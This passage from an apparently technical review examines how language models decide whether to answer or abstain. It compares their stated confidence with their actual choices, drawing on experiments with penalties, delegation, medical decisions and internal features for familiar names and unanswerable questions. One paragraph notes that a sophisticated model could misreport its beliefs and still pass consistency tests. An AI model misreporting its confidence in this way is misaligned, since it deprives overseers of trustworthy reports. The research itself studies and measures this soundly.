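| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule helped every model, which we would not expect from RiskEval alone. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, but the scores could also be this low if the models had reasonable confidence and applied too low a threshold.

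The wording of the prompt can also increase abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) with 500 short factual questions. One prompt contained only the scoring rule used by Kalai and colleagues. The other added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the share of questions declined, averaged over 12 versions of four models.

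| Threshold in the prompt | Scoring rule only | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The added line greatly increased abstention, but raising the threshold had almost no effect. With the scoring rule alone, abstention even fell slightly as the threshold rose. An abstention rate of 93% left little room for an increase, but Moon also tested four other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that declined only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line. Raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points. The added line's effect is evidence against the suggestion by Mohamadi and colleagues that prompts cannot overcome a trained habit of answering, although a prompt that makes a model abstain often may not make it respond to the stakes.

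Models also declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. This happened on an average of 13.5% of questions, and up to 40% for one version. A model that followed the rule with fixed confidence would never do this, but changing the prompt may have changed the model's confidence too.

Moon next gave each model its earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, so the model didn't have to estimate this itself, and the threshold, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. The small models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching between submitting and abstaining exactly as the rule requires. Two of them weighed the supplied probability against their own assessment of the answer, so the test doesn't completely isolate the use of the threshold. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but its ability to compare two numbers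 in a prompt did not carry over to ordinary questions, where its decisions about its own answers still hardly changed with the threshold.

An external rule did lead to more abstention as the threshold rose. Moon took the probability the models gave to "True" when judging their answers, rescaled it using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers whose rescaled probability was above the threshold. This kept 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, the rule's normalised utility was 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the models' own choices under the prompt with the added line. At the two higher thresholds, the differences were under 0.01.

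The external rule worked only when the scores were rescaled on suitable examples. When Moon rescaled them on general trivia and then applied the same rescaling to questions that covered many obscure subjects, utility at the 75% threshold fell below zero. The scores were too high for the new questions, so the rule let through too many answers. The rule controls how many questions a system answers, but it can't guarantee that answering is worthwhile.

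### Deciding whether to attempt a task

In these tests, a model can work out its answer before deciding whether to give it. An agent may have to decide before it starts work on a task it might fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) studies such decisions in three experiments.

In the first, researchers asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks in a single attempt. Separately, the models tried to solve the tasks. All were overconfident, though most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model might otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction.

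The second experiment added a cost for wrong answers. A model received nine offers of programming work, one after another. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. If it declined, it lost nothing. The penalty equals the reward, so the break-even chance of success is 50%. Before each decision, the model stated its estimated chance of success, and it could see its earlier decisions and results.

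Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They arranged these into 512 sequences of nine offers, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Each offer therefore had a 50% chance of being solvable, whatever had come before. On average, accepting every offer would earn nothing, and predicting perfectly would earn 50 cents per offer.

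The models differed in how much they learned from failure. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or decisions, and its profit stayed around zero. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, and its profit rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly by accepting fewer offers, as their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones improved only slightly. Despite repeated failures, every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50%.

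The decisions nevertheless agreed closely with the stated chances. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the cut-off in stated chance that best separated accepted offers from declined ones, and these cut-offs predicted nearly all the decisions. The models were risk-averse, requiring a stated chance above 50% before they accepted. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, and that the problem was in the estimates.

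That conclusion needs some qualification because the researchers chose the cut-offs to fit the decisions, and a low cut-off will fit any model that accepts nearly everything. The models also gave the probability and then the decision in the same short reply, which makes it easier to keep the two consistent. And a model that accepts only tasks it rates above 70% may be correcting for its own inflated estimates instead of avoiding risk, since 70% is the right cut-off if tasks it rates at 70% succeed half the time.

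The third experiment followed ten models through 499 multi-step software repairs. After each use of a tool, the model estimated its chance of success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs they would complete and more slowly on those they would fail, so their estimates became more informative at first and less informative later. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. An agent that uses such estimates to decide whether to continue may therefore get the least useful warning late in a task, after it has done most of the work.

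### Why confidence can predict refusals when penalties don't

The weak response to penalties is compatible with the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that confidence predicts abstention, because a model can use its confidence to choose which questions to decline and still set the wrong threshold. Suppose a calibrated model declines whenever its confidence is below 30%, whatever the penalty. It gets 100 questions and is 20% confident on 20 of them, 60% confident on 40 and 95% confident on 40. It answers 80 of the questions, getting 62 right and 18 wrong.

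| Penalty | Correct threshold | Score with the fixed 30% threshold | Score with the correct threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44 | 44 |
| 10 | 91% | −118 | 18 |

Confidence perfectly predicts when this model abstains at both penalties. RiskEval would still show that the model abstains at the same rate under both, and that it scores poorly when the penalty for errors is high. Kumaran and colleagues mostly examined how abstention varied between questions under one set of instructions, while Wang and colleagues examined how it varied between penalties.

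When a prompt states a penalty, the model also has to convert it into a confidence threshold. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 91% confident. A prompt that states the threshold removes this step. That may explain part of the difference between RiskEval and the experiment in which GPT-4o partly followed instructed thresholds, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small comparison of the two wordings, and the models Moon tested ignored thresholds that required no conversion.

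The choice of confidence score also matters. RiskEval evaluates decisions using only stated confidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal confidence could match its choices better. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence and token-probability confidence both helped predict refusals, so a decision that looks inconsistent with one score might look more reasonable given both.

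Results for GPT-4o suggest that the task and the prompt can strongly affect how often a model abstains. It declined 57% of factual questions when Kumaran and colleagues urged it to be careful, without any points at stake. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, it declined 21% of the GPQA questions and none of the medical ones. The questions differed in difficulty, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the announced penalty clearly wasn't the main influence on whether it answered. The frontier models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so this may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

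## How can one test whether a model uses more than its confidence score?

A model may answer one question and decline another that has the same confidence score. This difference could be random, but if it follows a pattern, such as more refusals on medical questions than on sports questions, the decision to abstain depends on information that the score leaves out.

### Comparing questions with the same score

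The test compares question groups, which are sets of questions that share a property other than the score. If the score contained everything the decision uses, the abstention rate at a given score would be the same in every group:

P(abstain | score, group) = P(abstain | score)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, if a model uses only its confidence score and declines 20% of all questions with a score of 80%, it should also decline about 20% of the medical questions with that score. Comparing overall abstention rates can't test this, because a model may decline more medical questions only because its scores on them are lower.

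Researchers rarely have many questions with exactly the same score, so they can sort the scores into narrow bands or fit a regression that includes both the score and the group. Kumaran and colleagues used a regression to find small effects of difficulty and wording on GPT-4o's refusals. Both methods can produce a false gap in abstention between groups, because one group's scores may be lower within each band, or the regression may assume the wrong shape for the link between score and abstention.

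### Three explanations for a gap

A real gap has three possible explanations. The score may be a noisy or coarse measure of a single internal confidence, the model may apply a different threshold to each group, or a separate signal may affect the decision to abstain.

Noise alone can produce a large gap between groups. Suppose a model abstains whenever its internal confidence is below 60%, and we look only at questions with a score of 80%. Internal confidence is 55% on one in ten questions in group A and on half of those in group B, and it is 85% on all the others. The model then declines 10% of group A and 50% of group B, although it uses only its internal confidence. A gap between groups therefore shows that the decision uses information beyond the score, but not that it uses information beyond internal confidence.

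The score in this example can even be calibrated. If internal confidence is calibrated, the model gets 82% of group A and 70% of group B right. With five questions from group A for every one from group B, its overall accuracy would be 80%, which matches the score.

Noise hides part of any real difference between groups. If the scores and their errors follow bell curves, and the errors are equally large in both groups, then

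gap in internal confidence at the same score = (1 − reliability) × gap between the groups' average internal confidence

Reliability is the share of the score's variation within a group that comes from internal confidence instead of noise. If the groups have average internal confidence of 80% and 60% and the reliability is 0.5, their internal confidence still differs by 10 points on average at the same score, because a high score in the less certain group is more likely to be an overestimate.

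This problem is well known in the social sciences. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that researchers who adjust for an imperfect measure often find effects that don't exist. With large samples, false positive rates approached 100% in some cases, so testing more questions makes the error more likely. The rates were highest when the measure was moderately reliable. A later analysis, *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, attributes a similar pattern to an artefact but also warns that large samples make spurious correlations easier to detect.

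A coarse score causes the same problem, because one value covers many levels of internal confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Its internal confidence could vary widely among questions with that score.

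The other two explanations can produce the same gap. Suppose that in both groups, the model's internal confidence is 55% on 10% of the questions, 75% on 40% and 89% on 50%. If the model requires 60% confidence to answer in group A but 80% in group B, it again declines 10% of the questions in group A and 50% in group B.

To see how a model could use a separate signal, suppose its internal confidence is 55% on 10% of the questions in each group and 85% on the rest. In both groups, it declines to answer if its confidence is below 60%. In group B, it also declines another 40 of every 100 questions, where its confidence is 85%, because they contain an unusual name. The name has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

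The table compares the three cases, assuming that internal confidence is calibrated. Each cell gives group A first, then group B.

| Explanation | Abstention rate | Accuracy if the model answered everything | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy score | 10%, 50% | 82%, 70% | 85%, 85% |
| Different thresholds | 10%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 83%, 89% |
| Separate signal | 10%, 50% | 82%, 82% | 85%, 85% |

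Researchers can tell these cases apart by accuracy, but not by abstention rate. For the third column, they also need answers to the declined questions, which they can get by asking the model for a best guess after each refusal, as Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *I-CALM*.

Real data will rarely be this tidy. An unusual name may well make an error more likely, and a model may be more overconfident in one group than in the other. Two of the explanations also overlap, because a cue that makes the model more reluctant to answer every question in a group has the same effect as a higher threshold for that group.

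### Detecting a different threshold

Statisticians have faced the same problem in studies of discrimination. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. One group of borrowers may still repay more often than another because it includes more very safe applicants. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives an example in which two groups face the same threshold but repay at rates of 71% and 64%. Comparing these rates would wrongly suggest that the first group faced a stricter standard.

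One solution is to estimate the thresholds and the distributions of risk together, as *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) does with 4.5 million police stops. Gaebler and Goel object that such estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions. They prove a simpler rule: a group faces a stricter threshold if decision-makers choose its members less often and the chosen members succeed more often. For a language model, this means a group of questions faces a stricter threshold if the model answers a smaller share of them but gets a larger share of those answers right. In the table above, only the case with different thresholds meets both conditions.

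The rule requires that the share of cases belonging to one group consistently rises or consistently falls as the chance of success increases. The rule can fail when one group's chances are more spread out. In another of Gaebler and Goel's illustrations, the bank uses a 50% threshold for everyone, but it lends to 50% of one group, with a 62% repayment rate, and to 38% of the other, with a 67% repayment rate.

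The proof also treats the decision-maker's estimate as the true chance of success. This is a strong assumption for a language model, because its internal confidence may be too high in one group and accurate in another. Refusals alone can't show whether this assumption holds. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different beliefs combined with different losses can explain the same choice. For example, a refusal may come from low confidence and a lenient threshold, or from higher confidence and a strict threshold.

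### Data that can separate the explanations

Using several confidence scores together helps to detect noise in any one of them. If the group gap shrinks when a regression includes both token-probability and stated confidence, at least part of the gap came from what one score missed. If the gap remains, all the scores may be missing the same part of internal confidence. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, neither score fully captured internal confidence. Kumaran later used several scores jointly to predict both abstention and correctness.

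Repeated elicitation means asking the model for the same score many times and averaging the results. Averaging reduces random noise but not consistent error, so a gap that shrinks with more repetitions is probably due to noise. The method works less well if the model reasons to a different conclusion each time, since the average may then differ from the confidence it had when it made its decision.

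A finer scale helps only if the model uses the extra values. Dai and Wang found that models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 20, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, relative to each model's performance on the task. For GPT-5.2, this relative measure was 0.95 on the 0 to 20 scale and 0.92 on the 0 to 100 scale, where 1 means that confidence captures all the available information. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't spread the responses out, because the models still gave values close to 100.

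The most direct evidence comes from changing one cue while holding confidence fixed. For example, a researcher could tell a model that it has the same probability of being right on questions from two groups, and ask only whether it would answer. If the model accepts that number, any remaining gap in how often it answers each group must come from a different threshold for each group or a separate signal, not from noise in the score. But models don't always accept such a number, as Moon's experiments with small models showed.

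*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for decisions based on data with known probabilities. It divides the loss from a poor decision into the part caused by an inaccurate stated probability and a remainder. The remainder can arise because the model chooses badly given its belief or because it acts on a different belief from the one it stated.

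Sun and colleagues separated these causes of the remaining losses by giving GPT-5.5 the probability and asking only for the action. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the action that the probability implied, so its remaining losses in the ordinary test seem to come mainly from acting on a different belief. Without reasoning, it chose the implied action only 87% to 90% of the time, so it also had some difficulty choosing an action from the probability.

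### Whether actions reveal more than stated probabilities

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed two tests that don't require knowing a model's threshold. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, what it would decide about the same patient. Then they test whether the stated probability could be the belief behind the decision.

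The sufficiency test checks whether the stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses to choose its action. Suppose a doctor gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The doctor treats 40 of them. If the doctor chose those 40 using only the 30% estimate and perhaps a coin toss, about 12 of them should have the disease, the same 30% share as among the other 60. If 20 of the 40 have the disease and only 10 of the other 60 do, the doctor probably used information that the estimate left out.

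In general, when the stated probability is sufficient, the action adds nothing to it as a guide to the outcome:

P(outcome | action, stated probability) = P(outcome | stated probability)

This is the equal-confidence test with questions grouped by outcome. If the doctor uses only the stated probability, then at each probability the doctor should treat patients with and without the disease equally often. This holds even if the stated probabilities are inaccurate. For example, if half of the patients given a 30% probability have the disease, then half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients should have it.

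Noise can make a model fail this test too. In the earlier example, 500 questions from group A and 100 from group B might all have a score of 80%. The model declines the 100 questions with an internal confidence of 55%, of which it would get 45 wrong. It answers the other 500 and gets 75 wrong. It declines 45 of the 120 questions it would get wrong (38%), but only 55 of the 480 it would get right (11%). Refusals therefore help predict which answers would be wrong among questions with the same score, even though the model uses only its internal confidence to decide.

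A model that states random probabilities and acts at random would pass the sufficiency test, because its actions reveal nothing about the patient. The second test therefore checks whether actions shift as stated probabilities do. With two actions, the model should diagnose the condition more often as its stated probability rises. With three or more, there must be some set of weights for which this average rises:

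average weight at probability p = sum over actions of P(action | p) × weight of the action

An action's weight is how much more valuable the action is when the patient has the condition than when they don't. Diagnosing the condition might have a weight of 1, ruling it out 0, and declining to decide 0.5. Yamin and colleagues sort the stated probabilities into five groups and search for the weights that make the smallest increase from one group to the next as large as possible. If even the best weights give a decrease somewhere, the model fails the test.

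The tests apply to a broad class of decision-makers, including ones that make random errors. An agent in this class chooses the probabilities of its actions to maximise

average expected utility − C

where utility depends only on the action and the outcome, and C is a cost that depends only on the action probabilities. With one common choice of C, the agent picks actions by a softmax over their expected utilities. With another, it stays close to a default policy. Yamin and colleagues prove that every such agent passes both tests if it states its true belief. They also prove the converse, with a slightly looser condition on C: if a model passes both, some agent of this kind could hold the stated beliefs and produce the same behaviour.

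### Results on four medical tasks

The tasks were to judge whether a patient had structural heart disease, a person had diabetes or prediabetes, a child had a fever, or a crying infant had colic. The heart data came from hospital records and the diabetes data from a US telephone survey. The other two tasks used probability models built by an expert in pediatric medicine. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions of each.

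In the decision prompt, the researchers asked the model whether it could make a decision and, separately, what it would decide if it had to. If the model answered that it could not decide, they recorded a deferral. Otherwise they recorded its diagnosis. The model could therefore diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

All 16 pairings of task and model setting failed the sufficiency test. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to predict the true outcome from the stated probability, then added the model's action as a second input. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the mean squared error. The figure for Llama on diabetes is calculated from the reported averages.

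| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Infant crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

The gains were modest for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 outside heart disease. Only 8 of the 16 gains had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero, including all four for heart disease, so the 16 rejections may make the effect look more widespread than it is. Each patient also appears five times with the same outcome, so a test that compares similar data points may partly compare a patient with itself. For the random forest, the researchers kept each patient's repetitions together to avoid this, but they describe no such precaution for the independence test.

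Actions mostly shifted in the expected direction. Nine pairings showed a clear increase at every step, and six were compatible with no increase at some step. Only Llama on FEVER clearly failed.

Recalibration did not remove the leftover information. Yamin and colleagues adjusted the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, using a method that never reverses their order. All 16 pairings still failed the sufficiency test, and the estimated dependence increased in 15. This is unsurprising, because recalibration adds no information to a score and can lose some by merging different stated probabilities into one value.

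The paper attributes the failures to a mismatch between the probabilities models state and the internal information behind their decisions. Noise in the stated probabilities could explain at least some of the failures. When the researchers repeated the same question, these probabilities typically had a standard deviation of 9 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling the model how its estimate would be scored changed Llama's probabilities by about 22 points, but those of GPT-5 with high reasoning by only 7. Llama also had the largest average gain from adding the action, as one would expect if its stated probabilities measured its beliefs poorly.

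### What passing or failing can prove

If a model fails the sufficiency test, its stated probability does not fully describe the belief behind its action. The failure doesn't show whether the missing information is part of the model's internal confidence or a separate signal, or that the model abstains differently at the same confidence. The medical test combined deferrals with diagnoses, so the extra information could be entirely in which diagnosis the model chose.

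Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass the tests. Even a model that always states half of its real probability passes both, because the halved numbers contain the same information in the same order.

The sufficiency test also can't detect a model's use of signals that are unrelated to the outcome. If a model defers whenever a patient has an unusual name, and names are unrelated to disease, its deferrals don't help predict who is ill. To detect the effect, one would have to compare patients with usual and unusual names at the same stated probability. A model that passes with the outcome as the question group may therefore still fail with another group.

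How researchers collect the two responses also matters. Barkan and colleagues asked for the estimate and the decision in the same reply. Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations, which prevents a model from adjusting one response to fit the other but allows its belief to change between them.

### Inferring one belief from many responses

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, address the noise by inferring a single belief from 16 responses to each case. Three prompts asked how likely an event was and 13 asked for a decision. The cases involved screening for kidney disease, identifying a hidden opponent in the game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each decision prompt, the researchers fitted

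P(act) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a + b × log(belief ÷ (1 − belief)))))

Each prompt can have its own values of a and b, and therefore its own threshold, but the same belief underlies all 16 responses. For the most capable of the nine models, responses to one kind of prompt predicted responses to the other well, ranking about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Adding a second underlying number did not improve the predictions, so these tasks gave no sign of a separate signal. However, none of the prompts offered the option to decline, so a signal that affects only abstention would not have appeared.

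The fitted thresholds show how the same belief can lead to different decisions. Some prompts told the model to act above a probability of 33%, some described a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1, and some said a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. All three should produce the same threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the same, but weaker models used different thresholds for the three versions and often required a higher probability before accepting a bet.

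Smolin and Wilder found little link between decisions and outcomes after accounting for the inferred belief. For highly capable models, the link averaged below 5% on their measure, which divides the remaining covariance by how common the outcome is. This figure is not comparable with the percentage gains in the medical study. It is also low partly because they inferred the belief from all 16 responses, including the decision being tested.

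A further experiment supports the idea that beliefs change from run to run. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. Probabilities and decisions also generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. A probability from one conversation can therefore be a poor measure of the belief behind a decision in another, even if the model acts only on its belief at the time.

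## On which questions do models abstain differently at the same confidence, and why?

Few experiments compare abstention on different kinds of questions while holding confidence equal. The best evidence is that visible signs of difficulty help predict whether a model will hand a question to someone else, even after adjusting for its token probabilities. The next best evidence concerns familiar names. Researchers have turned refusals on and off by changing the activations that represent familiarity, but they did not hold confidence equal. For unanswerable questions, the activations contain information that token probabilities miss, but the models tested seem to make little use of it. Results are mixed on whether a model's choices reveal more about its errors than its confidence score does. The evidence is weakest for differences between topics, because those studies measured only how often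 models abstained.

### Questions that look hard

In Christopher Ackerman's Delegate Game, from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. The prompt first shows the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 60%.

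The 17 models played the game on graduate-level science questions and short factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. A separate test without a teammate showed which questions each model got right and, for some models, the entropy of the token probabilities across the answer options.

Because a model could do well simply by passing on questions that look hard, Ackerman adjusted for topic, type of answer, question length, the share of characters that were not letters and, for the science questions, difficulty as rated by people. Where token probabilities were available, he also adjusted for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. The resulting measure is a partial correlation. With decisions d, confidence c and a single sign of difficulty s, it is

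partial correlation = (r(d,c) − r(d,s) × r(c,s)) ÷ √((1 − r(d,s)²) × (1 − r(c,s)²))

where r is the ordinary correlation between two variables. Suppose decisions have a correlation of 0.5 with confidence and 0.5 with how easy a question looks, and those two have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. The partial correlation between decisions and confidence is then 0.38.

After these adjustments, abstention decisions had a partial correlation of at most 0.3 with whether the model had been right in the separate test. But correctness is a poor measure of confidence, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer. When entropy was used instead of correctness, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

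The reverse adjustment comes closer to a test at equal confidence. Ackerman held entropy fixed and measured how well the signs of difficulty together predicted the model's decision. They often correlated with the decision at least as strongly as entropy did. A model could therefore make different decisions on two questions it was equally uncertain about, depending on how difficult they looked.

Noise could account for part of this. Even on questions the models chose to answer, their answers differed from those in the separate test nearly 30% of the time, so the earlier entropy is an imperfect measure of confidence during the game. The estimate of how many people would know the answer also comes from the model, and may partly reflect the model's own confidence.

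Nearly 30% of the question properties that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy, which makes noise a less convincing explanation for them. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were more accurate than average on them. If the models had been acting on an accurate internal confidence, they should have answered those questions themselves. Either they used the form of the question directly, or their internal confidence was too low on questions of that form.

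In a simpler version of the Delegate Game, models had no teammate. They gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and could pass. This is closer to ordinary abstention, and the models' choices depended more on the difficulty rating than in the original game. Surface cues may therefore matter more when a model declines to answer than when it delegates.

Some models also tended to answer rather than delegate, whatever the question. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned this way, and some models had this tendency even when their teammate had been right every time. A general tendency like this lowers the confidence threshold for answering every question, so it can't explain differences between groups of questions. It does help explain why most teams scored well below what the better partner would have scored alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team beat both partners, by 5.4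 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

In regressions by Kumaran and colleagues, question difficulty had a clear effect on abstention at equal confidence in only one of the four models.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. It described the model's activity in terms of features, which are patterns of activation that tend to respond to a recognisable concept. One group of features pushes the model towards saying that it can't answer, and these are active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group, so a familiar name can make the model less likely to abstain.

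The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features during the Batkin question, the model made up an answer.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some responded to athletes, films, songs and cities that the model could recall facts about, and others to ones it could not. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat model refuse questions it could otherwise answer, and strengthening the "known" ones made it invent details about unfamiliar subjects. The researchers found the features in a version trained only to predict text, which suggests that later training attached refusals to an existing signal.

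This arrangement can produce confident errors when a model recognises a person's name but cannot recall the fact requested. Suppose a model recognises 100 names but can recall the birthplaces of only 60 of those people. If recognition alone suppresses the refusal, the model will answer all 100 birthplace questions and guess on 40. Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined the same question about a less famous researcher.

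These experiments changed the models' refusals directly, but neither study compared familiar and unfamiliar names at the same confidence score. Strengthening a familiarity feature might raise the model's confidence in its answer as well as suppress the refusal, so familiarity could be part of internal confidence rather than a separate signal. Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiment on Gemma has the same ambiguity.

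There is some evidence that token probabilities leave out information that a model's internal features carry about which cases are unknown to it. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) asked small models about capitals, official languages and currencies, changing only the entity in each form of question. For Gemma 2 2B, internal features detected the unknown cases with an AUROC of 0.93 to 1.00, while output uncertainty scored between 0.42 and 0.55, close to guessing. For Qwen2.5 3B, the ranges were 0.80 to 0.87 and 0.45 to 0.52.

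Fame does not seem to explain the whole difference. On a subset of the capitals matched for population, the internal signal still reached 0.96. But that subset had only 30 groups of questions, and the experiment tested whether the signal existed, not whether the model declined because of it.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

Wagner's main experiment concerns questions that have no definite answer for anyone. It used up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware benchmark for each of five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each question was answerable and answered correctly, answerable but answered wrongly, or unanswerable.

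Wagner compared two sources of information by training equally simple classifiers on each to make two distinctions. The first source was token-probability confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token. The second was the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

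| Source | Right against wrong answers | Answerable against unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Confidence was a fair guide to whether an answer was right but a poor guide to whether the question had an answer. Average scores for Gemma 2 2B show why. Both columns are in standardised units, so only the differences between rows matter.

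| Question group | Token-probability confidence | Answerability, read from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Gemma was about as confident in its answers to unanswerable questions as in its ordinary mistakes. If it abstained far more often on unanswerable questions than on ordinary ones at the same confidence, answerability would be an obvious candidate for the signal it uses besides confidence.

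The figure of 0.97 to 0.99 overstates how well the models represent answerability, because the two kinds of SelfAware questions come from different sources and use different vocabulary. A classifier given only the words of the question, with no language model, reached 0.87. Asking the models whether they could answer the question correctly also recovered some of the signal. The probabilities Gemma gave separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.88. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.81, but the Qwen models reached only 0.61 to 0.66. Confidence in a particular answer therefore lacks information about answerability that other scores may contain.

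A second set of questions, CREPE, removes much of the difference in wording. It contains questions that people asked on a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. Wagner used 500 questions with a false assumption and 500 without. The table shows how well different signals separated the two groups.

| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on token-probability confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
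| Words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.69–0.73 |

The internal signal is much weaker on CREPE than on SelfAware, but still better than anything the models reported. A classifier trained on SelfAware reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so the signal does not depend only on one benchmark's vocabulary.

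The models hardly used this information. In a follow-up with 120 sound and 120 false-premise questions, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false premise when asked only to answer. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. The instruction made both models object more often, but they got little or no better at choosing when to object.

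When Wagner used the classifier on Llama's activations to decide which questions should get the instruction, Llama challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the share of challenges aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%, which is less than the rough tripling of precision that the paper reports. Challenging a false premise is also easier than correcting it. When Llama always got the instruction, an automatic check confirmed a correct objection on only 47% of the false-premise questions.

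*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in models that reason at length. Internally, they distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but they fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. For the models in both studies, answerability therefore seems more like information they don't use when deciding whether to abstain than a hidden influence on that decision.

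An outside system can still use answerability. Wagner tested a rule that answers only when answerability and confidence are both above separate thresholds, with limits on how many unanswerable questions and wrong answers may get through. With Llama, this rule kept 12 of the 16 right answers in the test, a single score combining the two signals kept 13, and a threshold on confidence alone kept 5. These counts are too small to rank the two better methods, but they suggest that a threshold on confidence alone discards many right answers to block the unanswerable questions.

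### Answers that would be right or wrong

Zong and colleagues ask a model for its best guess after every refusal, which makes it possible to compare the answers it withholds with those it gives.

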